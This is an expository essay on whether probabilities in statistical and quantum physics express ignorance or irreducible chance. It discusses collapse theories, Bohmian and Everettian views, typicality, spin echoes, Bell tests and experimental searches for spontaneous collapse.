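Someone can therefore accept the premise of finite information and remain a determinist, either by describing the world in finite detail with strict rules, as in Kac's ring, or by keeping states indefinite and never letting them shrink. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) still describes "genuine indeterminism" as the result once small differences have had enough time to grow, but this assumes that only one of the possible futures becomes actual.

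Del Santo and Gisin present their theory as an alternative interpretation. Its predictions for measured quantities are meant to be the same as those of the usual theory. Van der Lugt explains that no experiment could tell the two apart, because we would have to measure a distant digit to find out whether it already has a value, and both theories agree that it has one after we measure it. We can then choose between them only by asking which is more natural. Van der Lugt sees one point in favour of open digits. Almost all real numbers have digits with no pattern, so in the usual theory the motion is deterministic only given a starting state that already contains an endless random sequence. It may seem more natural to let the digits arise as they are needed. A determinist can reply that the usual theory at least doesn't need an unknown process to produce them.

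The two theories might not stay equivalent. *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond* (2026) treats the question of when physical quantities become definite as a real problem of physics, whose solution will bring new predictions. If that is also true for the classical theory, a completed version could turn out to be false. At present the theory has no law for the process that is supposed to produce chance, so it can't be tested.

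### Unstable motion and irreducible probability

The chemist Ilya Prigogine thought instability was enough to make probability irreducible. In *The End of Certainty* (1997), which he wrote with the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, he argued that the basic laws for unstable systems should describe probability distributions instead of single trajectories.

Repeated doubling shows what attracted him to this view. Suppose the starting number is more likely to be large than small, with a probability density that rises in a straight line from 0.5 at one end of the range to 1.5 at the other. After one doubling the density runs from 0.75 to 1.25, and after two from 0.875 to 1.125. The slope halves at every step, and after ten steps the distribution is even to within about one part in 2,000. A single number jumps from place to place without spreading out. The steady approach to an even distribution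 therefore seems to be a law about probabilities that has no counterpart for trajectories.

But this law follows from the rule for single numbers. A number arrives at x after a doubling if it was previously at x/2 or (x + 1)/2, so the new density at x is the average of the old densities at those two points. This is enough to show that the slope halves. The density can spread out while each number still has an exact value, just as a crowd can spread through a room while each person still has a position.

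Jean Bricmont's main reply to Prigogine, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, was that unpredictability isn't indeterminism. The doubling rule is highly unstable, yet it gives each number exactly one successor. Svozil (2014), in *Locating possible sources of physical indeterminism*, similarly calls the instability discovered by Maxwell and Poincaré a form of indeterminism "or, rather, unpredictability".

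Prediction can fail even with perfect data. Svozil (2018), in *Indeterminism and Randomness Through Physics*, considers a computer built into a physical system. Logicians have proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Therefore, no general method can answer some questions about the machine's future, even if we know its exact starting state and each step follows strictly from the one before.

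Prigogine had a better argument when he questioned whether exact trajectories exist at all. Any region of phase space we could prepare, however small, contains points with very different futures, and he considered the single point an unjustified idealisation. If there are no such points, a distribution may be the most complete description there is. But Born also started from the premise that exact states don't exist, and that premise needs the same support whether or not the motion is stable. The motion of Born's particle between its walls isn't chaotic, yet an inexact velocity still eventually leaves its position undetermined, and instability only affects how soon this happens.

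## Does quantum mechanics make the probabilities irreducible?

Born and Prigogine had to argue that exact positions and velocities don't exist, whereas quantum mechanics starts from that claim. The state of a molecule is a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to every position, and no wave function gives a molecule both an exact position and an exact velocity. This doesn't by itself make chance irreducible, because the basic equation for the wave function is as deterministic as Newton's. Physicists disagree about where chance comes in, if at all.

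### From amplitudes to probabilities

Born proposed in 1926 that the probability of an outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude. If a molecule has an amplitude of 0.6 for being in the left half of a box and 0.8 for the right half, the probability of finding it is 0.36 on the left and 0.64 on the right. For 100 independent molecules that each have an amplitude of 1/√2 for the left half, the amplitudes multiply to 2⁻⁵⁰, so the probability of finding them all on the left is the square of this, 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

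Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so they can cancel each other. A photon polarised at 45° has equal amplitudes for vertical and horizontal, and it passes a vertical filter half the time. All such photons pass a filter set at 45°, but only half would if each were already either vertical or horizontal. *Quantum randomness is chimeric* dwells on how odd it is that the same state gives a certain result in one measurement and a random result in another that is almost identical. Turning the 45° filter by one degree stops about 3 photons in 10,000, and the wave function doesn't determine which ones.

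That excludes the simplest kind of ignorance, but not every kind. In Schrödinger's example, each photon had its own hidden number, which gave the right percentages without any chance. *Quantum randomness is chimeric* itself suggests that the randomness may come from the countless uncontrolled particles of the measuring apparatus, which would make it epistemic.

Born's rule applies at a measurement, and between measurements the wave function follows the deterministic Schrödinger equation. But a measuring device is also made of atoms. If the Schrödinger equation also holds for those atoms, a device that measures a molecule with amplitudes for both halves ends up with amplitudes for both readings, yet observers only ever see one. This is the measurement problem, and the status of quantum probability depends on how one solves it.

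### Collapses, hidden positions or many branches

In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tulio Weber modified the Schrödinger equation so that the wave function of each particle collapses at random moments to a region about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. Muciño Gómez (2026), in *Topics on Foundations of Physics*, gives their proposed rate as about 10⁻¹⁶ per second, which means a single particle collapses on average once in some 300 million years. A pointer with 10²³ particles undergoes about ten million collapses a second, and one is enough to put the whole pointer in one place. Nothing in the present state determines when a collapse happens or where it is centred, so if this theory, known as GRW, is true, these probabilities are irreducible in the strict sense.

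Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics keeps the Schrödinger equation and lets the wave function guide particles with exact positions. To yield Born's rule, it has to assume that the starting positions are distributed according to the square of the wave function. The dynamics then preserves this distribution, much as classical mechanics preserves phase-space volume. Born's rule therefore has the same status as the statistical postulate for a classical gas, and it raises the same questions about ignorance, frequencies and typicality. Bohm's defenders usually add that nobody can learn the positions more precisely than the rule permits. Muciño Gómez disputes this, arguing that the proofs of this limit assume without justification that all information is stored in the positions of particles.

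Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 to keep the Schrödinger equation and add nothing to it. Every possible outcome then happens, each in its own branch of the wave function, and someone who knew the whole wave function would know every future event. This makes it unclear what a probability of 36% could mean. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace answer by considering how a reasonable person should bet. They argue that if two branches have equal amplitudes, swapping the prizes between them makes no important difference, so she should care about both equally. She can divide unequal branches into equal pieces, 9 for the left half of the box and 16 for the right, and should then bet as though the probabilities were 9/25 and 16/25, or 36% and 64%.

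Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, found some problems in the formal version of this argument and suggested corrections. Even a flawless proof would only tell us what credences to have. *Making sense of Born's rule* (2020) objects that it is still unclear what an objective chance could be when every possible outcome happens.

GRW, Bohm's theory and Everett's theory all fit the experiments that established Born's rule, so the rule's success doesn't show that chance is basic. Chance is basic in GRW, but Bohm's and Everett's theories are deterministic, and people dispute whether the weights of Everett's branches count as probabilities.

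### Random kicks to a gas

David Albert, whose past hypothesis and uniform distribution Loewer built on, suggested in the 1990s that if GRW is true, its chances could also explain why gases spread and ice melts. Te Vrugt, Tóth and Wittkowski (2021), in *Master equations for Wigner functions with spontaneous collapse*, connect this proposal with Albert's complaint about explanations that appeal to our ignorance.

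Albert's mechanism relies on the rare microstates forming thin threads in phase space. A collapse shifts the gas by a small random amount, which will almost certainly move it off any thread it is on. A law of nature then provides the kind of smooth distribution that we had to assume for the roulette wheel, so we no longer need a separate probability for the starting microstate.

Estimates for a litre of air are encouraging. If we count each molecule as one particle, there are about 2.5 million collapses a second. Each gives a nitrogen molecule a random kick of around 1.6 centimetres per second, which turns its path by about 3 parts in 100,000. If each collision with another molecule magnifies this deviation 200 times, the molecule is on an entirely different course after two collisions, and it soon disturbs its neighbours.

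In a gas of 100 molecules, one collapse would occur about every three million years, which is far too rare to explain how the molecules spread through their box in a fraction of a second. Albert accepted this consequence. Te Vrugt and colleagues report his remark that, if he is right, nobody should expect a perfectly isolated gas of about 10⁵ particles to behave as thermodynamics requires. Such a gas would have a collapse about once in 3,000 years.

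His supporters can reply that no gas has been isolated forever. Somebody filled the box from a cylinder, and the cylinder, pump and air contained enough particles for collapses to scramble the molecules before the box was sealed. That would explain why small gases start in ordinary microstates. But once the box is sealed, the 100 molecules are already in some particular state, so a probability for that state expresses ignorance of it, even if chance produced it.

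Te Vrugt and colleagues tested the mechanism by simulating about 8.4 million particles in two dimensions. They joined a warmer and a cooler half, let the temperatures even out for a while, and then reversed all the velocities. Without collapses, the temperature difference came back, as Loschmidt would have expected. They then repeated the reversed run, adding random kicks to represent collapses. The kicks' effect on the momenta was more than 10²⁷ times stronger than the original GRW values imply, but the temperature difference still came back. The kicks changed the fine details of the temperature pattern and barely affected the large-scale pattern.

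This is evidence against Albert, but I would not call it decisive.

The temperatures had only partly evened out before the reversal, and the calculation treats the particles as classical points. Rounding errors also disturb every run, including the one without kicks. In an older simulation, Orban and Bellemans found that rounding errors alone kept a reversed system from fully recovering its starting state, and concluded that this kind of backward behaviour is unstable.

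Muciño Gómez explains the negative result by arguing that, after a collapse, a heavy object moves for a long time almost exactly as Newton's laws require. He concludes that collapses can't both leave the motion classical and disturb it enough to rescue a gas from a bad microstate. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the calculation behind it concerns the centre of mass of a heavy body. A litre of air can move smoothly as a whole while a tiny kick changes the path of one of its molecules. In Muciño Gómez's own proposal, collapses only put a system into a definite macrostate, and the rest of the explanation is the usual argument about the majority of microstates. The proposal therefore relies on the uniform measure that Albert had hoped to do without.

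Even if Albert's mechanism works, it explains only what happens after a low-entropy start, as with the Ehrenfests' urns.

### Billiards, bumper cars and a coin

In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue more broadly, without relying on GRW, that every successful practical use of probability originates in quantum uncertainty magnified by collisions.

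Take a ball that is about to hit another. The more narrowly its wave function confines it, the less definite its sideways velocity is, and the faster the wave function spreads on the way. The best compromise still leaves the point of impact uncertain by

Δb = 2√(ħl / mv)

where l is the distance between collisions, m the mass of the ball and v its speed. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius. The number of collisions before the uncertainty is as large as the ball is therefore

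n = ln(r/Δb) / ln(1 + 2l/r)

Albrecht and Phillips worked this out for four cases:

| System | Radius (m) | Uncertainty Δb (m) | Collisions n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen in air | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.3 |
| Water at body temperature | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 |
| Billiards | 0.029 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 1 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |

The negative number for air means that the uncertainty already exceeds the size of the molecule before the first collision. The paper uses a distance between collisions in air about five times the usual figure, but the usual figure still gives an uncertainty about eight times the molecule's radius. The result therefore holds for gases and liquids, where no wave function is narrow enough to determine which molecule hits which.

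Albrecht and Phillips's argument about coin tosses is much weaker. They start from an uncertainty of about a millisecond in the timing of human nerve signals, which they trace to molecules jostling in water. If the hand and the flip each contribute 5 metres per second, the flight time varies by about 0.7 milliseconds. They calculate that the number of turns then varies by half a turn, enough to make heads and tails equally likely. But their coin is one centimetre across and spins about 640 times a second. A coin flipped by hand turns some tens of times a second, and at 40 turns a second the variation is only 0.03 of a turn. Something else, such as variation in the strength of the flip, would have to account for most of the unpredictability. They themselves call the calculation a plausibility argument and admit that it leaves out important factors.

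A more general weakness in extending these examples to all practical probabilities is that quantum uncertainty could randomise a result without accounting for the probability people actually use. Suppose a billiards player's aim is off by a thousandth of a millimetre. By the same formula, that error grows to the size of a ball after two or three collisions, long before the eighth. Albrecht and Phillips could answer that the error came from the player's nerves, and so from quantum events. Perhaps it did, but those events are over by the time the cue strikes the ball. Someone who knew the exact error could predict the next few collisions, so a probability for them is epistemic even if the error had a quantum origin.

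Albrecht and Phillips invite critics to find a single counterexample, and the physicist Sean Carroll suggested the millionth digit of π. The digit is certainly not a quantum event, yet anybody who doesn't know it should give each value from 0 to 9 a probability of 1/10. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the fairness of such a bet depends on how someone picked the digit, and that the picking involved neurons or a roulette wheel. This reply is good for a long series of bets but less convincing for one bet on one named digit, where 1/10 seems reasonable however the question arose. And if every human choice counts as a quantum event, their claim is harder to refute than they suggest.

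Nor does "quantum" mean "irreducible". In Bohm's theory, the uncertainty that they magnify is uncertainty about where the particles already are.

### A gas without trajectories

Wallace (2021), in *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics*, begins with the same spreading of molecules but draws a different conclusion. If a molecule's wave function is much wider than the molecule by the time of its first collision, the collision leaves both molecules with amplitudes for every direction, instead of sending each off in one. The two molecules are then entangled, meaning that neither has a wave function of its own. After a few collisions, nothing in the quantum state resembles small balls moving on definite paths. The classical picture from which Boltzmann, Lanford and Deng and colleagues derived the Boltzmann equation is therefore false for real air.

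Why does the equation work, then? Wallace uses a way of writing a quantum state as a function on phase space, called the Wigner function. Its equation of motion is the one that a classical *probability distribution* obeys, plus corrections that are usually small for such a gas and vanish exactly while molecules fly freely. So a single quantum state moves through phase space like Gibbs's whole ensemble and not like one of its members. One can derive the Boltzmann equation from it by the same steps as before, but f now describes the actual quantum state of one gas, and the probabilities are those of Born's rule. (The Wigner function can be negative in places, so we can't simply treat it as ignorance about hidden points.)

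This changes the answer for the 100 molecules. In a classical box, there is already a fact about whether they are all on the left. But if a nitrogen molecule is confined to within a nanometre, its velocity is indefinite by about 1 metre per second, and a tenth of a second later its wave function extends over about 11 centimetres. If nothing has recorded where the molecules are, and if the wave function is the complete state, there is no fact yet about which half each one is in. The probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is then the chance that somebody who looked would find them all on the left, and even complete knowledge of the present state could not improve on it. In Bohm's theory, each molecule does have a position, so the probability again reflects ignorance.

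Physicists usually represent ignorance of the quantum state by a density matrix, which is calculated from a list of possible wave functions and their weights. Wallace points out that different lists can give the same density matrix. For example, no measurement can distinguish an equal mixture of vertically and horizontally polarized photons from an equal mixture of photons polarized at 45° and 135°. Also, a molecule entangled with its surroundings has no wave function of its own, and a density matrix is the most complete description of the molecule by itself. Wallace concludes that we can always read the density matrix of a gas as its actual state, and never need a second layer of probability to represent our ignorance of that state.

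His best example is Brownian motion, the jiggling of a small particle in a fluid. In a classical model, someone who knew the exact state of the fluid could predict every jiggle. In the corresponding quantum model, the jiggling stays just as random even when the surroundings begin in a single, fully specified quantum state.

We can read density matrices this way, but that doesn't prove we must. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* argues that Wallace's reduction fails without the assumption that an individual system's state really is a density matrix. The paper accepts this assumption but still finds ignorance in the theory. Physicists replace the full density matrix with a simplified one that keeps only the relevant quantities, and this second matrix expresses what they know. On that view, statistical mechanics contains both irreducible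 probabilities and probabilities that reflect ignorance.

Wallace also has to assume, roughly, that the starting state contains no hidden correlations that would later drive the gas away from equilibrium. He treats this as a constraint on the actual quantum state instead of a probability, but he doesn't derive it, and it plays the same role as Boltzmann's assumption of molecular disorder.

### Thermal parts of a definite whole

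Entanglement can also make part of a system look thermal even when the state of the whole is completely known. Two particles can share a definite wave function while a measurement on either one alone has two equally likely outcomes. This conflicts with Laplace's view that complete knowledge of a whole includes complete knowledge of its parts.

Popescu, Short and Winter, in *The foundations of statistical mechanics from entanglement* (2006), extended this to large systems. They divide a "universe" into a small system and a large environment, and suppose that the whole has a single wave function, subject to some constraint such as a fixed total energy. Standard statistical mechanics would treat all the allowed wave functions as equally probable and average over them to get a density matrix for the small system. They proved that almost every *individual* wave function gives the small system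 nearly the same density matrix. The average distance between the two is at most

d_S / √d_R

where d_S is the number of independent states open to the small system and d_R the number open to the whole under the constraint. A distance of 0 means that no measurement on the small system could tell the two apart, and the largest possible distance is 2.

One of their examples is a row of atomic magnets, called spins, in a magnetic field. Suppose there are 100 spins, half of them pointing against the field, and we examine only ten. Then d_S is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and d_R is the number of ways to choose 50 spins from 100, about 10²⁹. The average distance is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹². The fraction of wave functions for which the distance exceeds a millionth has more than ten trillion zeros after the decimal point.

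So a small system can have thermal probabilities even though nobody is ignorant of anything and no ensemble exists. This is an advantage over Jaynes's view, in which the canonical distribution described somebody's information. But "almost every" again requires a measure, now over wave functions, and the use of the uniform one has to be justified. *Necessity of entanglement for the typicality argument in statistical mechanics* (2025) notes that introducing such a distribution may seem to restore the postulated probabilities of the ensemble approach, and calls this a subtle and rarely discussed point. The requirement is at least mild, as it was for classical typicality.

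Popescu and colleagues also describe their results as "kinematic, rather than dynamical". They show that thermal behaviour is typical among wave functions, and they expect most systems to evolve towards it, but they don't prove that any system does. Von Neumann had earlier come closer, proving that under certain conditions on the energy levels, and for most ways of dividing the possible states into macrostates, every starting wave function has long-run averages that match equilibrium. Muciño Gómez objects that turning such averages into statements about what we observe requires Born's rule, and so requires solving the measurement problem first.

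### A single starting state for the universe

The quantum version of the Albert-Loewer package puts a uniform probability distribution over the initial wave functions that the past hypothesis allows the universe, and uses Born's rule for the probabilities of what people observe. Chen (2019), in *Time's Arrow in a Quantum Universe*, proposes removing the uniform distribution.

The past hypothesis picks out a set of wave functions with, say, d independent directions. The set contains infinitely many wave functions, but only one density matrix gives every direction in it the same weight, 1/d. Chen suggests that this density matrix *is* the initial state of the universe, with no true wave function behind it for us to be ignorant of. It contains no more information than the past hypothesis, and it replaces the wave function in the basic equations. A few wave functions in the set would make entropy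 fall. Chen no longer has to call them improbable starting states, because on this proposal they are only a minute part of the single initial state.

Classical mechanics allows nothing quite like this. A distribution over classical microstates doesn't affect how any molecule moves, so even if we declared it to be the state of the universe, we would still need to say where the molecules are.

The proposal sharpens an old problem with the vagueness of the past hypothesis, which describes large-scale quantities such as temperature and density. These don't mark out an exact set of wave functions. Drawing the boundary of the set slightly wider makes no physical difference if the real state is a wave function, but it changes the real state if that state is the density matrix, because the matrix depends on the boundary. Chen considers both a law with an exact boundary and one with a vague boundary.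 In either case, each acceptable boundary fixes one initial state, so we don't need a probability distribution over the states inside it.

Chen and Albert both have to assume that the universe began with very low entropy. The theorem of Popescu and colleagues makes this assumption look even stranger, since nearly all wave functions of a given energy describe equilibrium. Muciño Gómez tries to do partly without it, arguing that a collapse can have a substantial probability of leaving a system far from equilibrium because Born's rule doesn't assign probabilities by phase-space volume. This may explain the initial state of a particular system, but a collapse acts on the existing wave function, and he doesn't show that collapses in a universe in equilibrium would produce the low entropy we see everywhere.

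The kind of probability that remains in Chen's theory depends on how one solves the measurement problem. With GRW collapses, it is irreducible chance. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* describes a Bohmian version in which the particles still need exact starting positions, and the density matrix supplies a probability distribution for them. In this version, Chen has removed the distribution over quantum states but kept one over positions, which is much closer to what Boltzmann had. In the Everettian version with an exact boundary, the laws would fix both the first state and everything that follows, a possibility Penrose called strong determinism. The number 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would then be the weight of some branches in the only possible history, and treating that weight as a probability would depend on Deutsch and Wallace's argument about betting.

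## Could an experiment decide?

No instrument can measure whether a probability reflects ignorance or chance, but some of the theories behind these readings make different predictions, and experiments have already ruled out a few. The earliest of these experiments tested whether the second law of thermodynamics is exact.

### Grains that rise by themselves

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown described how tiny grains in water jitter without ever stopping. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far such a grain should wander if molecules are hitting it from all sides:

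⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

Here ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance along one direction after a time t, T is the temperature, η is the viscosity of the liquid and a is the radius of the grain. R is the constant in the gas law, and N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 2 grams of hydrogen. In Einstein's example, which *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007) repeats, a grain about a thousandth of a millimetre wide typically moves 6 thousandths of a millimetre in one minute and twice as far in four. Everything in the formula except N can be measured with ordinary instruments, so we can count molecules by watching grains through a microscope.

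The French physicist Jean Perrin did this, and he also counted grains at different heights. Grains in a still liquid should thin out with height as the air does:

n(h) = n(0) e^(−wh/kT)

where w is the grain's weight minus its buoyancy and k is R/N. In one series, with grains of a yellow resin about 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre wide, Perrin compared four levels, each 0.03 millimetres above the last. The numbers of grains were in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12, close to the steady fall that the formula predicts. His value for N was about 7 × 10²³, and the modern one is 6.02 × 10²³.

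Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, explained that Brownian motion violates the strict form of the second law. A grain denser than water sometimes rises, and the energy that lifts it comes from the heat of the water around it, which the strict law forbids. People who wanted to keep the law exact had been able to deny that molecules exist, but they couldn't deny what anyone could see through a microscope. The law still holds in practice for large objects. By the same formula, a one-kilogram brick has a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ of being a centimetre off the ground.

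### Counting particles

The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg made a more direct test of the statistics by counting the gold particles in a small volume of liquid at regular intervals. In a series of 518 counts, the average was 1.55 particles. Von Smoluchowski (1915) compared these counts with theory in *Etude par la théorie moléculaire de l'inversion des processus thermodynamiques irréversibles*.

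If the particles move independently and their average number is ν, the probability of finding n of them is

W(n) = e^(−ν) νⁿ / n!

For two particles this is 0.255. The speed at which particles diffuse determines how long a count of two should last, which is 1.38 intervals on average. Since periods with two particles make up 25.5% of the time, the gaps between them must average 1.38 × (1/0.255 − 1), or about 4 intervals. The table gives von Smoluchowski's predictions and Svedberg's results, measured in intervals between counts:

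| Particles | Duration, predicted | Duration, observed | Gap, predicted | Gap, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 1.66 | 5.54 | 4.48 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 3.16 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 4.05 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 8.09 | 7.13 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 20.9 | 16.0 |

The published table has 8.16 for the predicted gap with one particle, but the formula gives 3.16. The agreement is worst for four particles, which rarely appeared. Von Smoluchowski claimed only that the data confirmed the size of the numbers and their general pattern.

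These gaps are recurrence times, which Zermelo had used as an objection to Boltzmann. A count of a few particles recurs within seconds. But a count of 17 has a probability of about 10⁻¹², so at one count a second it would appear about once in 31,000 years. If the volume started with 17 particles, an observer would see the number fall and never return to 17, and would call the process irreversible. Under the same formulas, a change from one particle to three is exactly as common as a change from three to one, as Loschmidt's objection requires. Svedberg's counts roughly agree.

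Svedberg's measurements of how far particles move were six to seven times too large in 1906 and still three to four times too large in 1907, according to *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion* (2020). *New treatments of density fluctuations and recurrence times for re-estimating Zermelo's paradox* (2014) also notes that von Smoluchowski's calculation assumes particles that don't influence each other, whereas molecules in a gas collide. So the counts alone don't establish how often a gas returns to an unusual state. But together with Perrin's work, they leave little doubt that the second law is statistical.

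Exner and Schrödinger wanted to conclude that the laws for single molecules are statistical too. Brownian motion does not support that conclusion, because the formulas of Einstein and von Smoluchowski require many small, nearly independent pushes, and molecules that move deterministically can produce them.

### The spin echo

In 1950 the American physicist Erwin Hahn found a way to recover order that seemed lost. The nuclei of many atoms behave like tiny magnets, which physicists call spins. In a strong magnetic field they line up slightly, and a radio pulse can tip them sideways. The tipped spins then turn together around the direction of the field and give off a radio signal. But no field is perfectly even, so some spins turn faster than others. Soon they point in every direction and the signal disappears.

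Suppose one spin turns faster than the average by an angle δ each second. After a time τ it is ahead by δτ. A second pulse now flips all the spins over, and each one's lead becomes a lag of the same size. The spin still turns faster than the average, so after another time τ its position relative to the average is

−δτ + δτ = 0

This is true for every δ, so all the spins point the same way again and the signal comes back as an echo. Suppose the fastest spins gain 50 turns a second and the second pulse comes after a tenth of a second. They are five turns ahead when the pulse arrives and back in line a tenth of a second later. (Hahn's original experiment used two equal pulses, which produce a weaker echo.) The echo fades with longer waits because the spins disturb each other and the molecules drift to places where the field is different.

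The pulse does to the spins roughly what Loschmidt imagined doing to the velocities of a gas's molecules, so people have used it to test definitions of entropy. Gibbs's ensemble entropy stays constant throughout, which fits with the order being recoverable. Coarse-grained entropy, which ignores fine detail, rises as the spins fan out. In 1998 the philosophers Katinka Ridderbos and Michael Redhead took the experiment as a refutation of coarse-graining, arguing that coarse-grained entropy would still be at its maximum when the echo arrives, which would make the echo "completely miraculous".

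*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* replies that this depends on when we coarse-grain. If we follow the exact distribution and blur it only to calculate the entropy, the entropy falls again at the echo. If we blur the distribution at every step and calculate the next step from the blurred version, we discard the detail that produces the echo, so we can't predict it. The objection affects only those who insist on the second procedure.

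The drawback of the first procedure is that it makes entropy fall in a system that nobody is disturbing any longer. The *Field Guide* accepts this as a rare case in which skilful experimenters have prepared an exceptional state. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) avoids the fall by changing the macrostates. Because the field varies from place to place, a spin's direction comes to depend on the position of its nucleus, and the paper argues that macrostates must describe directions and positions together. Entropy defined this way never decreases during an echo.

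Supporters of the ignorance view can explain the echo by saying that somebody who knows about the first pulse has information that the missing signal doesn't reveal, and should therefore assign a lower entropy than somebody who doesn't know. That is good advice about what to expect, but the echo itself doesn't depend on what anybody knows. Suppose two samples give no signal, one whose spins have only just fanned out and one whose spins are really disordered. The same pulse produces an echo in the first and nothing in the second. The critics are therefore right that the order is in the sample. *The spin-echo system reconsidered* even defends coarse-graining without appealing to ignorance, arguing that physics needs a boundary between the microscopic and large scales whether or not we can calculate the fine details.

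The echo also shows that random disturbances to the spins, if there are any, are weak over the time the experiment takes. It can't show that there are none, because an echo is never perfect and the missing part could be due to chance or to unrecorded interactions.

### Pairs of distant particles

In Schrödinger's model, each photon had a hidden number that determined whether it would pass a filter, and the model predicted the right percentages. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found that this kind of explanation can fail for pairs of particles.

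One way to see why is to treat the experiment as a game. Two particles fly to stations far apart. Each station picks measurement 1 or 2 at random and gets the result plus or minus. The particles win if their results match, unless both stations picked measurement 2, in which case the results must differ. Suppose that each particle carries a hidden instruction for either measurement, and that nothing at one station can affect the other. Call the instructions L1 and L2 for the left particle and R1 and R2 for the right. To win in the first three cases, the pair needs

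L1 = R1, L1 = R2 and L2 = R1

But then L2 equals R2 as well, and the pair loses in the fourth case. No set of instructions wins in more than three of the four cases, so the particles can win at most 75% of the time on average. For suitably entangled particles, quantum mechanics predicts up to about 85%.

Experiments before 2015 had already found more than 75%, but in some a signal could have travelled between the stations in time, and in others the detectors missed too many particles. In 2015 a team in Delft closed both loopholes using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. Light takes 4.3 microseconds to cover that distance, and each station chose and finished its measurement in less time. The team won 196 of 245 rounds, where 75% would have been about 184. Local instructions would produce a score that high at most about 4% of the time. Teams in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado,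 published much stronger results with photons the same year. In 2023 a team in Zurich used superconducting circuits 30 metres apart and won 75.9% of more than a million rounds. That is only slightly above the limit, but the excess is over 20 times the typical random variation.

These tests rule out a large class of deterministic theories, including one that Boltzmann might have liked. If the entities in his hidden medium push only on their immediate neighbours, and no influence travels faster than light, the medium can't explain the results. Bohm's theory can explain them, because in it a measurement on one particle instantly affects the motion of the other. Everett's theory can too, because in it each measurement has more than one outcome.

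The argument also assumes that the choice of measurement is independent of the hidden instructions. In 2018 physicists tested this by using light from two distant quasars to choose the measurements. The light had been travelling for about 8 billion and 12 billion years, so a common cause would have to be at least about 8 billion years old. A determinist can still suppose that conditions in the early universe fixed both the particles' instructions and the choices. No experiment could exclude this, but the same reasoning would undermine any medical trial that assigns patients to treatments at random. *Does Chance Hide Necessity?* (2014) concludes that determinism remains possible after Bell and that the choice between determinism and indeterminism is at best a philosophical matter. This is correct as far as Bell's theorem goes, although other experiments may still bear on the choice.

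Commercial quantum random number generators don't settle the matter either. *Quantum randomness is chimeric* points out that passing the standard statistical tests proves little, since other sources of random numbers do about equally well. A proof that the output is irreducibly random holds only if its assumptions are true.

### Looking for collapses

Collapse theories such as GRW, on which Albert based his explanation of why gases spread, differ from ordinary quantum mechanics in ways that experiments can detect. Because each collapse kicks a particle, matter should warm up very slowly by itself, and charged particles should give off radiation. Bohm's and Everett's theories in their usual forms predict neither effect.

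Most searches test a later version of GRW called continuous spontaneous localization, or CSL, in which a random noise acts on particles all the time. It has two adjustable constants, a rate λ and a length r. *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (2026) gives the heating of an atom of mass m as

3ħ²λm / (4m₀²r²)

where m₀ is the mass of a proton or neutron. The original GRW values are about 10⁻¹⁶ per second for λ and 10⁻⁷ metres for r. With these, a kilogram of matter gains about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, enough to warm a kilogram of water by three thousandths of a degree over the age of the universe. The 2026 experiment used a gas of caesium atoms and could have detected an extra 2.9 × 10⁻³² watts per atom. That is extraordinarily sensitive, but still about four billion times too weak to test the original values.

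Radiation is a much better test. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched for X-rays in a detector built to find dark matter. It contains 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon under a mountain in Italy, with 494 sensors to detect flashes of light. The xenon is both the source of the expected X-rays and the material that detects them. At high energies, the 54 protons in a xenon nucleus should radiate in step, so their contribution to the signal is proportional to 54², or 2,916, while that of the 54 electrons is proportional to only 54. At lower energies, the X-rays have wavelengths as long as the atom is wide, and radiation from the electrons and protons partly cancels because their charges are opposite. Earlier searches had not allowed for this cancellation.

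Data from July to November 2021 showed no significant excess over the nine known sources of background. Aprile and colleagues concluded that λ/r² is below 3.0 × 10⁻³ per second per square metre, at 90% confidence, a limit about 135 times tighter than the previous best. The original values give

10⁻¹⁶ / (10⁻⁷)² = 10⁻²

which is more than three times too large. They differ from the best fit by 9.1 standard deviations. The experiment also tightened the limit on a rival theory, the Diósi-Penrose model, in which gravity is responsible for collapse, by a factor of about five.

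For Albert's purposes, a collapse rate three times lower would make little difference, since a litre of air would still undergo a great many collapses every second. The exclusion also applies only to white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) considers noise that dies away above some energy E₀, which reduces the radiation at energy E by the factor

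E₀² / (E₀² + E²)

If E₀ were 0.1 kiloelectronvolts, the 10-kiloelectronvolt X-rays would be 10,000 times rarer. X-rays at 1 kiloelectronvolt, the lowest energy in the search, would be about 100 times rarer, and the original values would be allowed again. Assuming that the noise dies away at high frequencies may be reasonable, since most physical noise does, but it adds another constant that can be adjusted to avoid a negative result.

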